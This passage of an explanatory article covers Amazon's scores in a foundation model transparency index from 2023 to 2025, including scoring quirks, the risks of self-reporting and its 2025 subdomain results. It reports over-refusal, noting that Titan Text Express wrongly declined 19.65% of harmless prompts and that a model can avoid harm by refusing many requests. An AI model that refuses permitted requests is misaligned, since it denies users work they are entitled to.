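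Companies don't always repeat new disclosures in later reports. AI21 Labs left out all three figures when it reported on a newer model in 2025, and its score fell to 66.

### Some odd results

Amazon again received no point for disclosing who owned the hardware on which it trained the model. It presumably used its own cloud, but the researchers do not award points for guesses. In 2025 Amazon won the equivalent point by listing the AWS services it had used to train its newer models, which suggests that the earlier omission was an oversight.

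The scores for harm tests are harder to explain. Amazon had reported that Titan Text Express had a harmful response rate of 0.14% and wrongly declined 19.65% of harmless control prompts. The second figure matters because a model can avoid harmful responses by refusing many requests. Few product documents disclose this trade-off so openly. Even so, Amazon received no point for evaluating intentional harm, perhaps because an overall rate reveals little about any particular kind of misuse, such as fraud.

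On unintentional harm, Amazon oddly won the follow-up point, for tests that outsiders could reproduce, without winning the point for the tests themselves. The index's critics had complained in 2023 that such pairs of questions count the same thing twice.

Amazon would have scored 44 if all three of these decisions had been in its favor. It would still have ranked second from last, because the next company up, Google, scored 47.

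### Letting companies choose and report

Letting companies choose their own flagship model may tempt them to submit the one they are most comfortable describing. Hugging Face replaced BLOOMZ with StarCoder, a code-writing model from another open research project, and took first place with 85. Nothing suggests that Amazon gamed the choice; Titan Text Express was the natural successor to the model scored in 2023. Still, some of the difference between Amazon's two scores reflects the change from a preview model to a finished product.

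Self-reporting has its own risks. The researchers can check whether an answer is specific enough and whether a linked document says what the company claims, but they cannot inspect Amazon's training data or internal test results. A company can also raise its score just by putting more work into the report. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. In the 2025 edition, companies gained 9.71 points on average between their first and final scores, compared with 1.25 for the eight companies that disputed their scores in 2023.

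This looks like the "pay-to-win" problem that the critics had predicted, but extra effort can also give the public new information. In 2025 Amazon at first declined to describe the stages of its new model's release. After the researchers responded, Amazon added that it had run a private beta for four to five weeks with internal and external customers before the public launch, which earned it the point.

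### The 2025 edition

By the third edition, in December 2025, Titan Text was no longer Amazon's flagship. Amazon submitted Nova Premier, which it had launched that April, and scored 39. It ranked sixth of 13 companies, below the average of 40.69.

Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the index, so Amazon's drop from 41 to 39 does not mean that it had become less open. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and nine stayed the same. Many of the altered questions were stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to improve.

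Amazon's rise in the ranking is also less impressive than it looks. Several competitors fell sharply on the new questions, with Meta losing 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Only seven of the 13 companies submitted reports, and Amazon came fifth among those. The researchers judged the other six, including the three lowest scorers, on what they and their AI agent could find.

The scores in Amazon's report, which Stanford CRFM published, add up to 6 of 34 points upstream, 15 of 30 for the model and 18 of 36 downstream. Amazon did well on policies and safeguards and badly on what went into the model and what happened once people used it:

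| Subdomain in 2025 | Amazon's points |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for customers and developers | 5 of 5 |
| Acceptable use policy | 4 of 5 |
| Release | 6 of 8 |
| Data acquisition | 2 of 12 |
| Data properties | 0 of 5 |
| Compute | 1 of 9 |
| Model information | 0 of 4 |
| Usage data | 1 of 5 |
| Impact | 0 of 7 |

Amazon received many of its zeros for partial answers. It named the types of chip it had used but not how many. It mentioned a licensing agreement with the New York Times but did not make clear whether it licensed data from anyone else. It wrote that the training data covered more than 200 languages but not the proportion of each. When asked how much data it had used, Amazon replied that it does not disclose this and instead gave the length of text the model can process.

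Amazon scored zero on other indicators because of its wording. It received no point for writing that its Nova models "are not disclosed to be derived from other models", but would have received one for stating plainly that they were not derived from other models. It did receive a point for stating that it does not coordinate evaluations with governments.

Tests for harm remained a problem. Amazon listed five groups of risks it had considered, but published measurements for only two: frontier risks, such as help with making weapons, and general safety. It published none for fairness, robustness or privacy. The researchers required results for a majority of the listed risks, so Amazon did not earn the point.

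The 2025 edition scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five landed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. That would fit Amazon's record since 2023, though Meta's fall from first place among the five to last suggests that some companies can avoid embarrassment with less effort than others. Amazon's 2023 score of 12 is still the lowest in the index's history, two points below the 14 that xAI and Midjourney received in 2025.
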